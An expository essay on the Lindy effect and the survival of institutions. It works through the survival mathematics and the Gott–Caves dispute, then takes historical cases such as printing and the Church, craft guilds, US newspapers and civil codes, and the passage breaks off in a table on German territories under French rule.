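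In the broad version of the Lindy effect, remaining life expectancy rises with age. This is true of any group whose hazard rate keeps falling as its members age. If the hazard rate is constant, remaining life expectancy stays the same at every age. In the narrow version, remaining life expectancy equals current age.

A group of institutions can fit the broad version but fall far short of the narrow one. Suppose institutions aged 100 had 50 years left on average, and those aged 500 had 55. Remaining life would rise with age, but the narrow version would forecast 500 more years for the older group, about nine times too many. Ord points out that Taleb's official definition is the broad one, although Taleb's best-known examples fit the narrow one. Taleb's blog post *Some (mis)Understanding of life Expectancy, with some good news* (2021) uses a standard between the two, in which remaining life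 eventually grows in proportion to age, but not necessarily one for one.

### The arithmetic of "as long again"

The narrow version is also ambiguous, because "expect" can refer to the median or the mean. In the median version, half of the institutions that reach any given age go on to double it. Let t₀ be the age at which this pattern begins. Half of the group reaches 2t₀, a quarter reaches 4t₀ and an eighth reaches 8t₀. At each of these ages the surviving share is t₀ divided by the age, which gives the survival function

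S(t) = t₀/t, for t ≥ t₀

If the pattern began at age ten, a tenth of the group would reach 100 and one in a hundred would reach 1,000. The density of lifespans is t₀/t², and dividing it by S(t) gives a hazard rate of 1/t. An institution aged 50 therefore has a risk of about 2% a year, and one aged 500 has a risk of about 0.2%. The chance that an institution of age t lasts at least x more years is

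S(t + x)/S(t) = t/(t + x)

For the next decade, this gives 50/60, or 83%, at age 50 and 98% at age 500.

The survival function t₀/t is a Pareto distribution, in which survival falls as a fixed power of age: S(t) = (t₀/t)^α, with α = 1. *Lindy's Law* (Eliazar, 2017) explored the link between this distribution and the Lindy effect. The Lindy effect involves no particular length of time, so doubling in age is equally likely at 5 and at 500. If the same is true of tripling and every other multiple, the chance of surviving from one age to another depends only on the ratio between them, and only power functions behave this way. The doubling rule alone is not enough, because the median remaining lifetime does not determine a unique distribution, as *On the median residual lifetime and its aging properties* (Lillo, 2005) notes.

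The mean version also leads to a Pareto distribution, but a different one. Balbi and Grimaldi (2024), in *Technosignatures longevity and Lindy's law*, adapt Eliazar's proof to the question of how long signs of alien technology might last. Suppose the average remaining life at age t is p times t. The average remaining life also equals the area under the survival curve beyond t, divided by S(t), so

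∫ₜ^∞ S(u) du = p·t·S(t)

Differentiating both sides and rearranging gives

S′(t)/S(t) = −(1 + 1/p)/t

so S(t) = (t₀/t)^(1 + 1/p). If average remaining life equals age, p is 1 and the exponent is 2. In that case only a quarter of institutions double their age. One aged 100 has an average of 100 years left but only an even chance of lasting another 41, because a few extremely long lives pull up the average. In the median version, by contrast, the average remaining life is infinite. The two versions therefore can't both be true of the same group. The median version is easier to use for forecasting, and the Lindy estimates below are based on it.

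### How hidden differences produce the effect

The most obvious explanation for the Lindy effect is that institutions grow stronger with age. They learn from mistakes, build up savings and gain loyal supporters, and Taleb argues that some things benefit from shocks. But the average risk of failure in a group of institutions can also fall with age even if none of them changes.

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 organizations, half have a 10% risk of ending each year and half have a 1% risk. Nobody can tell from the outside which are which.

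| Years since founding | Fragile organizations left | Sturdy organizations left | Risk to the group in the next year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | 500 | 5.5% |
| 10 | 174 | 452 | 3.5% |
| 20 | 61 | 409 | 2.2% |
| 50 | 3 | 303 | 1.1% |

The group's risk falls by more than half in twenty years because most of the fragile organizations close, even though each organization's own risk stays the same. (If the two rates apply continuously rather than once a year, the risk after 20 years is 2.3%.) An old organization is therefore probably a sturdy one, but it was just as sturdy on the day it opened.

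The effect fades once the fragile members have gone. In this group the risk can never fall below 1%, so an organization aged 500 is hardly safer than one aged 50. Ord shows that for the effect to continue indefinitely, some members' risks must be arbitrarily close to zero. If constant risks are spread evenly between zero and a maximum K, the group's survival function is

S(t) = (1 − e^(−Kt))/(Kt)

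At high ages this is close to 1/(Kt), the same shape as the median version of the narrow Lindy effect. *The Median Residual Lifetime* gives a related result, with an example using the lengths of strikes. If each strike has a constant chance of ending, and those chances vary between strikes according to a gamma distribution, the median time left rises linearly with the time already elapsed.

A group can show the Lindy effect even if every member's risk of failure rises with age. Ord shows mathematically that this can happen when each member's risk rises as any fixed power of its age, as long as the members differ enough in how high their risk is. The effect does not appear if risk rises exponentially, as it does for adult humans, whose remaining life expectancy falls as they get older.

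Finkelstein and Vaupel's *The relative tail of longevity and the mean remaining lifetime* describes simulations in which greater differences between individuals lengthened the tail of unusually long lives, while backup parts and the ability to repair damage shortened it. *Not All Memories Age the Same* (2026) found that the risk of removal fell with age in all six kinds of Wikipedia content it studied. The risk fell most steeply for the most volatile content, which the paper attributes to selection, since a frequently edited fact that is still there has survived many chances to be removed.

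Mixing different kinds of institution can have the same result. Suppose a list contains equal numbers of new public companies, with a 7% risk of disappearing each year, and new international organizations, with a 1% risk. After fifty years, about 96% of the survivors would be international organizations. Someone who ignored the difference would conclude that institutions become safer with age, even though neither kind did. This may partly explain why old institutions seem durable, since lists of them usually mix universities, churches, parliaments and firms.

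### Random walks and ignorance

Luck can also produce a Lindy effect. In 2021 Taleb suggested modeling a thing's health as a random walk that ends when it hits a minimum level. An organization's savings, for example, might rise or fall each year with equal probability until they run out. Organizations that have lasted a long time usually have savings well above zero, so they are safer for now, even though nothing about how they work has improved. In this model the chance of surviving to age t, S(t), falls as one over the square root of t, so half of the institutions that reach a given age survive to four times that age. Their median remaining life is therefore three times their current age. But this requires gains and losses to balance. If savings tend to shrink, very long lives become much rarer and the effect eventually disappears.

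The last explanation needs no pattern in actual lifespans, only a forecaster who knows very little. In 1814 the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined drawing balls from an urn that contained an unknown mixture of black and white, putting each one back before the next draw. If every possible mixture is equally likely at first, and the first n balls are all white, the chance that the next is black is

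1/(n + 2)

If each year of survival counts as drawing a white ball from an urn, an institution that has lasted 98 years has a 1% chance of ending in the next year. The chance that a run of white balls at least doubles is close to a half, which matches the Lindy estimate. The mixture in the urn stays the same while the forecaster's beliefs about it change.

The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott reached the same rule in a different way. When he visited the Berlin Wall in 1969, it was eight years old. He reasoned that he had no cause to think he had come at a special moment, so there was a 50% chance that his visit fell in the middle half of the Wall's existence. In that case the Wall would last between two and two-thirds and 24 more years, and it came down 20 years later. Gott (1993), in *Implications of the Copernican principle for our future prospects*, turned this into a general method. The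 chance that something lasts at least Y times its present age again is

1/(1 + Y)

This is the median Lindy rule in another form. It also implies a 95% chance that a thing's remaining life will be between 1/39 and 39 times its current age.

### Gott's tests and Caves's dogs

Gott tested the method on the 44 Broadway and off-Broadway plays that were running on May 27, 1993, the day his paper appeared. By 2016, 42 had closed, all within the 95% ranges he had predicted. He also tested it on the 313 world leaders in power that day. In *Longevity of the human spaceflight program* (2007), he reported a success rate of 94.55%, with one case undecided, assuming that no leader would still be in office after the age of 100.

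These results are less impressive than they seem. In *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age*, the physicist Carlton Caves (2000) pointed out how wide the ranges are. The musical *Cats* had run for 3,885 days, so Gott's method predicted that it would run for between 100 more days and 415 more years. The 94.55% for world leaders is closer to the prediction, but a very different figure would have been surprising. If someone picks a moment without regard to how old things are, about 95% of the things that exist then will be in the middle 95% of their lifespans, whatever kind of thing they are. Gott calculated from life tables that 96% of people would die within his 95% ranges, even though human lifespans don't show the Lindy effect.

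Caves's main objection is that Gott's argument works only for someone who doesn't know the thing's age. Someone who knows it should start with an estimate of how likely each lifespan is for things of that kind, rule out the lifespans that are now too short, and keep the relative probabilities of the rest unchanged. For example, the European Coal and Steel Community had a 50-year treaty that took effect in 1952. In 1992 it was 40 years old, so Gott's rule would have given it an even chance of lasting at least until 2032. Anyone who had read the treaty would have expected it to end in 2002, which it did.

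Gott also defended the rule with a calculation that assumed almost no prior knowledge of how long a thing would last. He gave equal weight to every order of magnitude of the lifespan T, which makes the probability density proportional to 1/T. He then divided by T again, because a thing with a longer lifespan is less likely to be at any particular age when someone sees it. Caves replied that a longer-lived thing is also more likely to exist when someone looks, and that this exactly cancels that division. Gott's rule therefore follows only if the forecaster's initial probability density was already proportional to 1/T², which is reasonable only for something with no identifiable time scale.

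Caves argues that human institutions have time scales because the people who run them and are loyal to them change over a generation or a lifetime. The journal *Nature* was 123 years old in 1993, and under Gott's rule it had a 50% chance of lasting another 123 years. If an established journal instead had a constant one-in-sixty risk of closing each year, the chance would be 13%. A compromise in which the risk falls with age, but more slowly than under Gott's rule, gives 30%.

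Over ten years, the same three assumptions give 92%, 85% and 89%, so the choice between them matters much less for a ten-year forecast than for a hundred-year one. Caves adds that current information, such as a journal's number of subscribers, is usually a better guide than its age.

Caves also tried to settle the matter with a bet. He collected the ages of 24 dogs belonging to people in his physics department and picked the six that were over ten years old. Gott's rule gave each an even chance of reaching twice its age. Caves offered to bet $1,000 on each dog that it would not, at two-to-one odds in Gott's favor, which under Gott's rule gave Gott an expected profit of $3,000. Gott declined, calling the bet biased and arguing that his formula would work for a dog picked at random from all 24, according to Physics World's *Life, longevity, and a $6000 bet* (2000). Caves reported in *Predicting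 future duration from present age* (2008) that all six dogs had died.

Gott and Caves were both right, Gott about the full group of dogs and Caves about the old ones. Forecasts about institutions are usually like Caves's bet, because people tend to ask about a particular university or church whose age they already know, and they often choose it because it is old.

### Calibrated but inaccurate

Ord explains how a rule can be well calibrated across a group but give bad forecasts for its members. Suppose that once a year, from each person's birth to their death, someone predicts that the person will live for as many more years as they have lived so far. The predictions are too low in the first half of each life and too high in the second half, so the method is well calibrated overall. But it gives a ten-year-old ten more years and an 80-year-old 80 more. Someone with a table of human lifespans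 could make forecasts that were equally well calibrated and much closer to the truth.

*Bathing Machines and the Lindy Effect* applies the rule to the wheeled huts in which swimmers once changed on the beach. They were in use for 185 years, from about 1735 to 1920. Doubling their current age gave an estimate within 25% of their total lifespan only between 1805 and 1851, about a quarter of the time. The same fraction applies to everything that has ended, because doubling is that accurate only between 37.5% and 62.5% of the way through a lifespan.

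The Lindy estimate is therefore a reasonable starting point for someone who knows only an institution's age. A forecaster who also knows how long similar institutions have lasted should generally use that record instead. The two methods give the same answer only if the record follows the curve t₀/t.

### What the records show

*Modelling the longevity of complex living systems* (Žliobaitė, 2024) describes a simple way to check how risk changes with age, by plotting the share of a group surviving at each age. If the plot is a straight line on ordinary axes, risk rises with age. If it is straight only when the vertical axis is logarithmic, risk is constant. If it is straight only when both axes are logarithmic, risk falls with age, as in a Pareto distribution.

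Žliobaitė applied this test to fossil mammals and found that the risk of extinction mostly didn't depend on how long a group had existed. The biologist Leigh Van Valen explained such results by arguing that species are always competing with others that are also changing, so past success brings no lasting safety. Extinction still isn't necessarily random, because some species can be much more vulnerable than others for reasons unrelated to age.

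The records of human institutions are more varied. Under the Lindy estimate, any 50-year-old institution has an 83% chance of lasting another decade. The last column of this table compares that estimate with the rates in the records.

| Group | How risk changes with age | Lindy effect? | Chance of lasting ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premodern states | Rises for about 200 years, then levels off | No | No comparable figure |
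| Empires | Roughly constant | No | 97% |
| National constitutions | Rises until about age 15, then falls | Only after the peak | About 70% overall, about 82% at age 50 |
| US federal agencies | Rises until about age five, then falls | Only after the peak | 67% for agencies created after 1945, 97% for those that existed in 1923 |
| International organizations | No clear pattern | Not shown | About 90% |
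| Public companies | Nearly constant, slightly lower in the first few years | No | 50% |

None of these groups shows the Lindy effect throughout its members' lives. The closest cases outside the table are the Chinese dynasties, in the small study that Kemp doubts, and ordinary businesses, whose failure rates often fall in their early years.

The constitutions closely match the Lindy estimate at age 50, but mostly by coincidence. At age 15, the Lindy estimate implies a yearly risk of nearly 7%, while Elkins's figure is under 3%. The rule is much too optimistic for public companies. Under the rule, a company that has been listed for 50 years would have an 83% chance of lasting another decade, compared with the 50% that a constant risk implies. The rule is too pessimistic for a 50-year-old empire and slightly too optimistic for a 1,000-year-old one.

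If an institution's yearly risk of failing is a constant k, the Lindy estimate of 1/t at age t is correct only when t = 1/k. That age is about 300 years for empires and about 14 years for public companies. The estimate overstates the risk before that age and understates it afterward.

The kind of institution predicts survival better than age alone. Ten-year survival ranges from 50% for public companies to 97% for empires, a wider gap than the Lindy estimate gives between institutions aged 50 and 500. Much of the gap between companies and empires comes from counting a company's merger as its end, but that choice also affects any forecast based on age.

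### Why older agencies and constitutions are safer

The Lindy effect appears most clearly among agencies that have survived their first few years and constitutions that have survived their first few decades. Hidden differences between institutions are a plausible explanation for both patterns, since politicians tend to close the worst agencies early and most constitutions that reach age 50 are in stable countries.

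Institutions may also become stronger with age. Young carmakers became less likely to fail over their first few years, even compared with similar firms, which is hard to explain entirely by differences in size or product range. But researchers can adjust only for differences they can measure. Ord notes that to separate the two explanations fully, they would need to inspect each member's own risk or run repeated experiments on it, and they can't found the same institution repeatedly.

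If age matters mainly because it reveals hidden differences, it deserves less weight once those differences are known. Someone who already knows that a country is rich, democratic and peaceful learns much less from the age of its constitution than someone who knows nothing about the country. Treating the country's stability and its constitution's age as separate reasons for confidence would count much of the same evidence twice.

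### Why a new kind of shock weakens the evidence

An institution's age is evidence of how well it survives the kinds of danger it has already faced. One that has lasted through many wars and recessions is probably good at surviving them. That helps with a new danger only if surviving it takes similar qualities, such as savings, public trust or the ability to change quickly.

In the group of 1,000 organizations, the survivors' yearly risk after 20 years is 2.2%, compared with 5.5% for a newly founded group with the same initial mixture. New organizations are therefore about two and a half times as likely to end in a given year. If a new danger added a 5% yearly risk to every organization, regardless of how well it withstood the old ones, the survivors' risk would rise to about 7% and the new group's to about 10%. New organizations would then be less than one and a half times as likely to end.

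The advantage can also reverse. If the new danger adds a 10% risk for the old organizations, because it makes their established procedures useless, and only 5% for the new ones, the old organizations' total risk becomes about 12%, against 10% for the new ones. This is the liability of obsolescence, and it could not have been predicted from the first twenty years of data.

Age didn't protect Bavaria's abbeys in 1802 and 1803, and it made no difference to which international organizations survived the First World War. Ord warns that under a Pareto distribution, forecasts for the very long term depend on lifespans far longer than any yet observed, and that a new phenomenon could cut those lifespans short.

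One way to allow for this is to count upheavals instead of years. Suppose an institution is 200 years old and has survived three upheavals as large as the one people now expect. The Lindy rule, which uses its age, gives it a 10/210 chance of ending in the next decade, or about 5%. Laplace's formula, applied to the upheavals, gives it a 1/(3 + 2) chance of ending in the next one, or 20%. The second figure is better suited to a decade that is certain to contain a fourth upheaval, such as the arrival of transformative AI, but it rests on only three observations and assumes that the new upheaval resembles the old ones.

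Both calculations also suffer from survivorship bias, because they look only at an institution that survived. The number of universities in Europe fell by a net 42% in the upheaval after the French Revolution, a loss that a surviving university's perfect record doesn't reflect. A better estimate would include the fate of every institution of the same kind in each upheaval.

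## What earlier technologies did to institutions

Earlier upheavals set off by new technologies are the nearest precedents for AI, and historians know what happened to many of the affected institutions, including those that closed. Some of these upheavals are also natural experiments, because the technology reached some places sooner than others for reasons unrelated to the strength of local institutions. Printing, industrial machinery and the internet each hurt some institutions badly and did little harm to others.

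### When new technology makes old skills worthless

In 1986 the management researchers Michael Tushman and Philip Anderson argued that a major new technology affects established firms differently depending on whether the firms' skills are still useful. A competence-destroying technology requires "new skills, abilities and knowledge" to develop and make the product, while a competence-enhancing one builds on what firms already know (definitions quoted in Rothaermel and Hill, 2005, *Technological Discontinuities and Complementary Assets*).

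Tushman and Anderson tested the idea on American airlines, cement makers and minicomputer makers. In the 1890s, cement makers began replacing upright kilns with rotating ones that burned powdered coal, which took very different skills to run. Later, longer kilns required the same skills as the first rotating ones. Airlines that switched to jets could keep their routes and most of what they knew about running an airline.

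New firms usually introduced the technologies that made old skills worthless, and many more newcomers then entered the industry. Established firms usually introduced the technologies that built on old skills, which tended to strengthen their position. The evidence on technologies that made old skills worthless comes from only two of the industries studied, because the airlines never faced one, according to AcaWiki's *Technological discontinuities and organizational environments*.

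Rothaermel and Hill studied four industries over 26 years and found that established firms could do well even after their technical skills became obsolete. Whether they did depended on their complementary assets, which are the other things a firm needs to sell a product, such as a repair service or a reputation. Electronic calculators, for example, needed little servicing, and ordinary office-supply stores could sell them, so the makers of mechanical calculators had nothing the newcomers needed. Biotechnology start-ups did need the large drug companies' experience in bringing drugs to market, so the drug companies could form alliances with them. *From Old Competence Destruction to New Competence Access*, a study of cancer drug research, adds that established firms' ability to get the new skills also matters.

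Replacing an old technology usually takes years. Utterback (1993), in *Radical Innovation*, cites research in which new technologies took 5 to 14 years from their introduction to outsell the old ones. Most threatened firms invested in the new technology, but they kept spending more on the old one, partly because managers' influence depended on it. Utterback also concludes that a technology that expands a market threatens established firms less than one that only replaces their product.

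### Printing and the Church

Johannes Gutenberg began printing with movable type in Mainz in about 1450, when scribes were already producing far more books than before. *Medieval Universities, Legal Institutions, and the Commercial Revolution* (Cantoni and Yuchtman, 2012) cites estimates by Eltjo Buringh and Jan Luiten van Zanden that between 900 and 1500, Western Europe's output rose from under 100,000 manuscripts a century to more than four million. Buringh and van Zanden also estimate that more than 12 million books had been printed by 1500.

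Printing had large economic effects. In 2011 the economist Jeremiah Dittmar found that cities with a press by 1500 grew much faster over the next century than similar cities, although they had previously grown no faster.

Church officials were early customers of the new printing presses. They used them to print indulgences, certificates that promised to reduce the punishment for sins. Martin Luther attacked the sale of indulgences in 1517, and printers soon spread his writings across Germany.

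In a 2014 study, the economist Jared Rubin tested whether printing helped the Reformation succeed. Printers preferred rich and literate towns, so comparing cities with and without presses could be misleading. Rubin instead used each city's distance from Mainz to predict whether it had a press, since printing spread outward from there. He estimated that having a press by 1500 made a city at least 29 percentage points more likely to be Protestant in 1600. This method works only if distance from Mainz did not affect religion in some other way. That is hard to be sure of, because cities near Mainz also shared a language and a political system in which local rulers could defy the pope.

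Some cities with printing presses stayed Catholic during the Reformation, including Venice, one of the largest printing centers in Europe. The Church lost most where rulers turned against it. Henry VIII closed about 800 religious houses in England and Wales between 1536 and 1540 and took their property, and Protestant rulers in Germany and Scandinavia also seized Church land.

The Catholic Church survived as an organization, partly by reforming itself. At the Council of Trent, which ended in 1563, bishops ordered dioceses to set up seminaries to train priests. Rome then issued a standard printed missal, the book of texts for the Mass, which made worship more uniform. But the Church never regained its control over what people read. Its Index of banned books, first issued under Pope Paul IV in 1559, kept its legal force until 1966, long after many Catholics had begun to ignore it.

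Some rulers delayed printing. The Ottoman sultan did not license a press for Turkish books in Arabic script until 1727, nearly three centuries after Gutenberg. Metin Coşgel, Thomas Miceli and Rubin argue that the sultans relied on religious authorities to justify their rule, and that mass printing would have weakened those authorities. Low demand for printed books may also have contributed.

### Why printing did not replace universities

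Universities survived the spread of cheap printed books, even though medieval lecturers had often read aloud from texts that students could not afford. Printing did ruin the business of stationers who rented out books in sections for students to copy.

But students also came to universities for training and degrees. Cantoni and Yuchtman argue that legal training was an important way medieval universities helped the economy. Graduates became administrators, codified laws and worked in the courts. Owning a law book did not qualify anyone for these jobs, and printers could not award degrees. In Rothaermel and Hill's terms, the right to award degrees was a specialized asset. Cheaper books also made teaching easier. Printing expanded the market for learning, and in Utterback's account, technologies that expand a market are less threatening.

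The Reformation threatened universities more than the printing press did. Enrollment at German universities fell sharply in the 1520s, when careers in the Catholic Church became less attractive. It recovered as Protestant rulers sought trained pastors and officials, and in 1527 Philip of Hesse founded a Protestant university at Marburg. In 2018 Cantoni, Dittmar and Yuchtman found that students at Protestant universities moved away from theology and toward subjects that led to secular jobs.

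### How the craft guilds ended

Craft guilds, usually made up of the masters of one trade in one town, had legal control over much of Europe's urban manufacturing for centuries but had largely disappeared by 1870. The dates don't fit well with the common explanation that factories caused their decline.

France abolished its guilds in 1791, when it had very few steam-powered factories. Prussia ended compulsory guild membership in 1810 and 1811, more than 25 years before its first railroad opened. Sweden abolished its guilds in 1846, Austria followed in 1859, and the North German Confederation removed most of the remaining restrictions in 1869.

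An earlier French reform shows how much the guilds' survival depended on the law. The finance minister, Jacques Turgot, abolished most of the Paris guilds early in 1776. He lost his post in May, and by the end of August, with manufacturing technology hardly changed, the government had restored many of the guilds in modified form.

Governments also abolished guilds in trades that machines had not yet changed. French carpenters and shoemakers, who went on working by hand for decades, lost their guilds in 1791 along with the weavers. If machines had been the main cause, guilds should have disappeared first in textiles and much later in other trades.

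Historians disagree about whether guilds were useful, but much less about how important politics was in ending them. In *The European Guilds* (2019), Sheilagh Ogilvie argues that guilds lasted because they benefited their members and the authorities, often at the expense of everyone else. Rulers enforced the guilds' monopolies in return for taxes, loans and political support. Guilds weakened early in England and the Low Countries, where governments became less willing to enforce their privileges, and lasted longer in much of Germany. S. R. Epstein viewed guilds more favorably, arguing in 1998 that they trained apprentices and helped spread new techniques. But he too concluded that they ended because states abolished them, not because they had failed to adapt.

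Guilds with political support could hold back a new technology. Guild weavers campaigned against a type of ribbon loom that let one worker weave many ribbons at once, and in 1685 the Holy Roman Emperor banned it.

Technology still played a part, especially in England, where the guilds declined without any single law abolishing them. Many manufacturers set up in places such as Manchester and Birmingham, which had no guilds to stop them. By 1835, when Parliament removed the towns' remaining powers to reserve trades for guild members, many guilds had little left to protect. Factory owners also had reasons to lobby for abolition elsewhere. Machines would probably have ruined many textile guilds eventually, but governments in most of continental Europe abolished them first.

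A few guilds survived by changing their purpose. London still has more than 100 livery companies, and most now concentrate on charity, education and social events. The Goldsmiths' Company still tests precious metals, as it has since the Middle Ages. In Germany, an 1897 law created chambers of crafts, which took over some of the guilds' supervision of apprenticeships.

### Parliament and the common law

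The British Parliament and the common law, the rules that judges develop through their decisions, adapted to industrialization over several generations. When Richard Arkwright patented his spinning frame in 1769, Manchester had no member of Parliament of its own. The Reform Act of 1832 gave it two seats and abolished the two held by Old Sarum, an almost deserted hill. Further acts in 1867 and 1884 extended the vote to many working men.

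Judges were slow to adapt the law to industrial accidents. In 1837 an English court denied damages to a butcher's employee who was hurt when an overloaded van broke down. Later judges relied on the case to rule that workers could not sue their employer over a colleague's carelessness. In 1897 Parliament gave workers in some dangerous industries compensation without proof of fault, but it did not abolish the judges' rule until 1948.

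The common law outlasted some of the courts that developed it. In the 1870s Parliament merged several courts of medieval origin, including the Court of Common Pleas, into a new High Court. Their judges kept working, and their past decisions remained valid.

Unlike the guilds, Parliament and the courts had no competitor that could legally do their work, and Parliament could change the law to suit itself. Both could therefore take sixty years or more to make changes that a business would have had to make much faster.

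### American newspapers and the internet

The First Amendment protects American newspapers from censorship but not from losing their advertisers. In 1970 Congress allowed some competing newspapers to combine their business operations, but most of these arrangements have since ended.

Newspapers sold several services as a bundle, and advertising paid for much of the reporting. The internet split up the bundle. Robert Seamans and Feng Zhu estimated that Craigslist, a website where most classified ads were free, saved advertisers about $5 billion between 2000 and 2007, most of which newspapers would otherwise have received. The Pew Research Center estimates that newspaper advertising revenue fell from about $49 billion in 2005 to less than $10 billion in 2020. Most of this decline came before chatbots began to answer readers' questions.

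About 5,400 American newspapers remain, 40% fewer than the nearly 9,000 in 2004, according to the Medill Local News Initiative's *Land of Lincoln, Land of Loss* (2026). This is a net loss of about 2.3% a year, while public companies disappear at a rate of nearly 7%. But the number of titles understates the decline. Daily circulation fell from between 50 and 60 million at the turn of the century to just over 15 million, according to Fortune (2025). Poynter (2025) reports that more than 270,000 newspaper jobs disappeared over two decades.

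Newspaper closures have recently become more frequent. The Medill researchers counted 170 between July 2025 and August 2026, compared with 136 in their previous annual report. The later count covers more than a year, so the weekly rate rose less sharply, from about 2.6 closures to nearly three. Most of the papers that closed were small, and some closed because their owners retired and could not find a buyer. Newsprint prices also rose nearly 18% in a year.

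Some surviving newspapers can no longer do much of the work they used to do. The *Southern Illinoisan* still publishes online every day and prints three editions a week, but it has three news reporters and two sports reporters for an area as large as Massachusetts and New Jersey combined.

Replacements appeared quickly for the parts of the newspaper that made money, such as classified ads, but local reporting has been much harder to replace. About 300 local news outlets, most of them digital, have opened in the past five years, while the Medill Local News Initiative's last three annual reports counted 436 newspaper closures. The new outlets are also in different places from many of the old ones. Medill's *The State of Local News 2025* (2025) found digital news sites almost entirely in metropolitan areas.

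In the U.S., 238 counties now have no local source of news, up 26 from a year earlier. The Medill Local News Initiative (2025) put the number at about 150 twenty years earlier. In southern Illinois, a nonprofit began paying students and freelancers to cover some of these areas in October 2026, with help from a $100,000 grant.

### Two shocks to San Francisco's hospitals

Newspapers had decades to respond to the internet. *Environmental Jolts and Industry Revolutions* (Meyer, Brooks and Goes, 1990) studied how hospitals around San Francisco responded to much faster changes, one temporary and one permanent.

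The temporary shock was a strike. On May 1, 1975, the area's anesthesiologists stopped work for 30 days, and most surgeons supported them. Hospitals lost much of their income almost immediately, and observers expected bankruptcies. Meyer and colleagues describe three hospitals that survived in different ways:

| Hospital | Position before the strike | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Memorial | Efficient, with large savings | Promised no layoffs and lived on its savings |
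| Community | Innovative, with many staff but small savings | Cut staffing and temporarily centralized decisions |
| Pacific | Close to bankruptcy | Permanently closed money-losing programs, laid off many staff and rehired selectively |

Memorial and Community returned to their old ways of working after the strike. Pacific's chief executive used the crisis to make changes that had been too difficult before, and said the hospital was in better shape afterward. Observers had expected Pacific to fail first.

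The permanent shock came in 1982 and 1983, when California and the federal government tried to cut health care costs by increasing competition. Insurers and government programs had been paying hospitals whatever treatment cost, plus a margin. Now hospitals had to bid for contracts to treat poor patients, and Medicare, the federal insurance program for older people, began to pay a fixed amount for each type of case. The authorities also ended a review process that had made it hard for competitors to open new facilities.

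Meyer and colleagues argue that these rules had such large effects because pressure had been building for years. The area had too many hospital beds, and new equipment let doctors do more procedures in their own offices. Health plans that negotiated discounts were growing fast.

Meyer and colleagues interviewed executives at 30 hospitals four times between July 1987 and January 1989. In the six weeks before the first interviews, two of the hospitals merged, three were acquired, and seven chief executives were replaced. Many hospitals had bought clinics and unrelated businesses, including a trucking company, and nearly all of those hospitals lost money. By 1989 they were selling these businesses and cutting staff. They were also moving profitable services, such as medical imaging, into joint ventures with their doctors, which the researchers call a "hollowing-out of the hospital".

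Some executives wrongly predicted that the area would have no independent hospitals by 2000. Washington Hospital in Fremont, for one, remained independent. The study ended too early to show which responses worked best in the long run, but it suggests that savings and temporary cuts are more useful in a short crisis than after a permanent change in how an institution earns its money.

### Speed, revenue or political protection

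These cases can help separate three possible causes of institutional death: the speed of change, loss of revenue, and loss of political protection. The table gives approximate times from the start of each change.

| Institution | Start of the change | Time to adjust | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catholic Church | Printing, about 1450 | About 70 years before the Reformation | Survived, but lost much of northern Europe |
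| Universities | Printing, about 1450 | About 70 years before enrollment fell | Most survived with new subjects and sponsors |
| French guilds | Spinning machines, 1760s | About 25 years | Abolished in 1791 |
| North German guilds | Spinning machines, 1760s | About 100 years | Lost their last major privileges by 1869 |
| British Parliament | Spinning machines, 1760s | More than 60 years before the first major reform | Survived by reinvention |
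| US newspapers | The web, mid-1990s | About 30 years so far | 40% fewer since 2004, with many survivors much weaker |
| San Francisco hospitals | New payment rules, 1982–83 | About five years before the interviews | Many merged, joined networks or shrank |

The speed of change alone explains little about which institutions persisted. Guilds in northern Germany had about four times as long to adjust as those in France, but both lost their powers. All three hospitals survived the 1975 strike, the most sudden of these shocks. Slow change probably did help Parliament and the common law, whose structural inertia would have been more dangerous if industrialization had taken only ten years.

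Loss of political protection best explains why some institutions ended suddenly. When rulers turned against monasteries and guilds, whole groups of them closed within a few years, including well-run ones. A guild could not keep its monopoly once the law stopped recognizing it. Loss of revenue better explains the decline of newspapers, which has been slower and less complete. A newspaper with loyal subscribers or a generous owner can carry on after nearby papers close.

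Political protection and revenue are hard to separate completely, because a legal privilege is often a source of income. A guild's monopoly let its members charge more, and hospitals lost income when the government changed its payment rules. The cases are also few and well known, so we can't tell from them how often each cause operates.

Technology can also affect whether an institution keeps its political protection. Printing helped Luther's ideas reach the princes and city councils that later closed monasteries, and industrialization created manufacturers who wanted to be free of guild rules. In both cases, the political decision that ended the institution came decades after the technology arrived.

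## What survived revolutions, conquest and regime change

Private law, the rules for dealings between private people, has often outlasted the government that enacted it. The rulers who closed monasteries and abolished guilds mostly left the law of sales, debts and inheritance alone. But after 1917 in Russia and 1949 in China, new governments ended most private ownership of land and industry within a decade.

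### The French and German civil codes

Napoleon's government enacted the French civil code in March 1804, but much of its content was older than the Revolution. The four drafters had all practiced law under the monarchy, and they drew on Roman law and regional custom as well as revolutionary statutes.

In 1814 the monarchy returned under Louis XVIII, whose brother the revolutionaries had executed. His constitution kept Napoleon's civil code in force until a law changed it. It also protected people who had bought land that revolutionary governments took from the Church and from nobles who fled. Canceling those sales would have turned several hundred thousand buyers against the king. But in 1816 his government abolished divorce, which the code had allowed and the Church opposed. France did not restore it until 1884.

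The French Civil Code has outlasted one constitution after another, partly because lawmakers kept changing it. Wives owed their husbands obedience until 1938, and a husband could object to his wife taking a job until 1965. A 2016 reform replaced most of the code's contract law. But the rule that people must pay for damage they cause through their own fault still has its 1804 wording, under a new article number.

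Germany's civil code took effect on January 1, 1900, when the country had an emperor. It stayed in force through the Weimar Republic, the Nazi dictatorship and the Allied occupation, and then in West Germany. Nazi lawyers worked on a replacement but never finished it. Communist East Germany used most of the code until 1976, and it returned there with reunification in 1990.

The code survived, but it did not protect everyone who relied on it. In 1968 the legal scholar Bernd Rüthers showed how judges in the Nazi period used its vague clauses, such as those on good faith and good morals, to deny Jews their rights. The text changed little, and the code kept working for most Germans.

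### German territories under French rule

French armies brought France's legal reforms to parts of Germany after 1792 and had left by 1815, so historians can see which of the imposed rules outlasted French rule. *The Consequences of Radical Reform* (Acemoglu, Cantoni, Johnson and Robinson, 2011) compared 19 German territories. France or rulers it had installed governed eight of them for between three and 19 years and never governed the other eleven. The paper dated four reforms in each territory: a civil code with equality before the law, the end of serfdom, the conversion of feudal landholding into ordinary ownership, and the end of compulsory guild membership.

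Five of the territories show how differently the reforms fared:

| Territory | Years under French rule | Ruler after 1815 | French civil code | Compulsory guilds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rhineland | 19 | Prussia | Kept until 1900 | Ended in 1795 |
| Westphalia | 6 | Prussia | Dropped in 1815 | Ended in 1809 |
| Brunswick | 6 | Its old dynasty | Dropped in 1814 | Restored in 1815, ended in 1864 |
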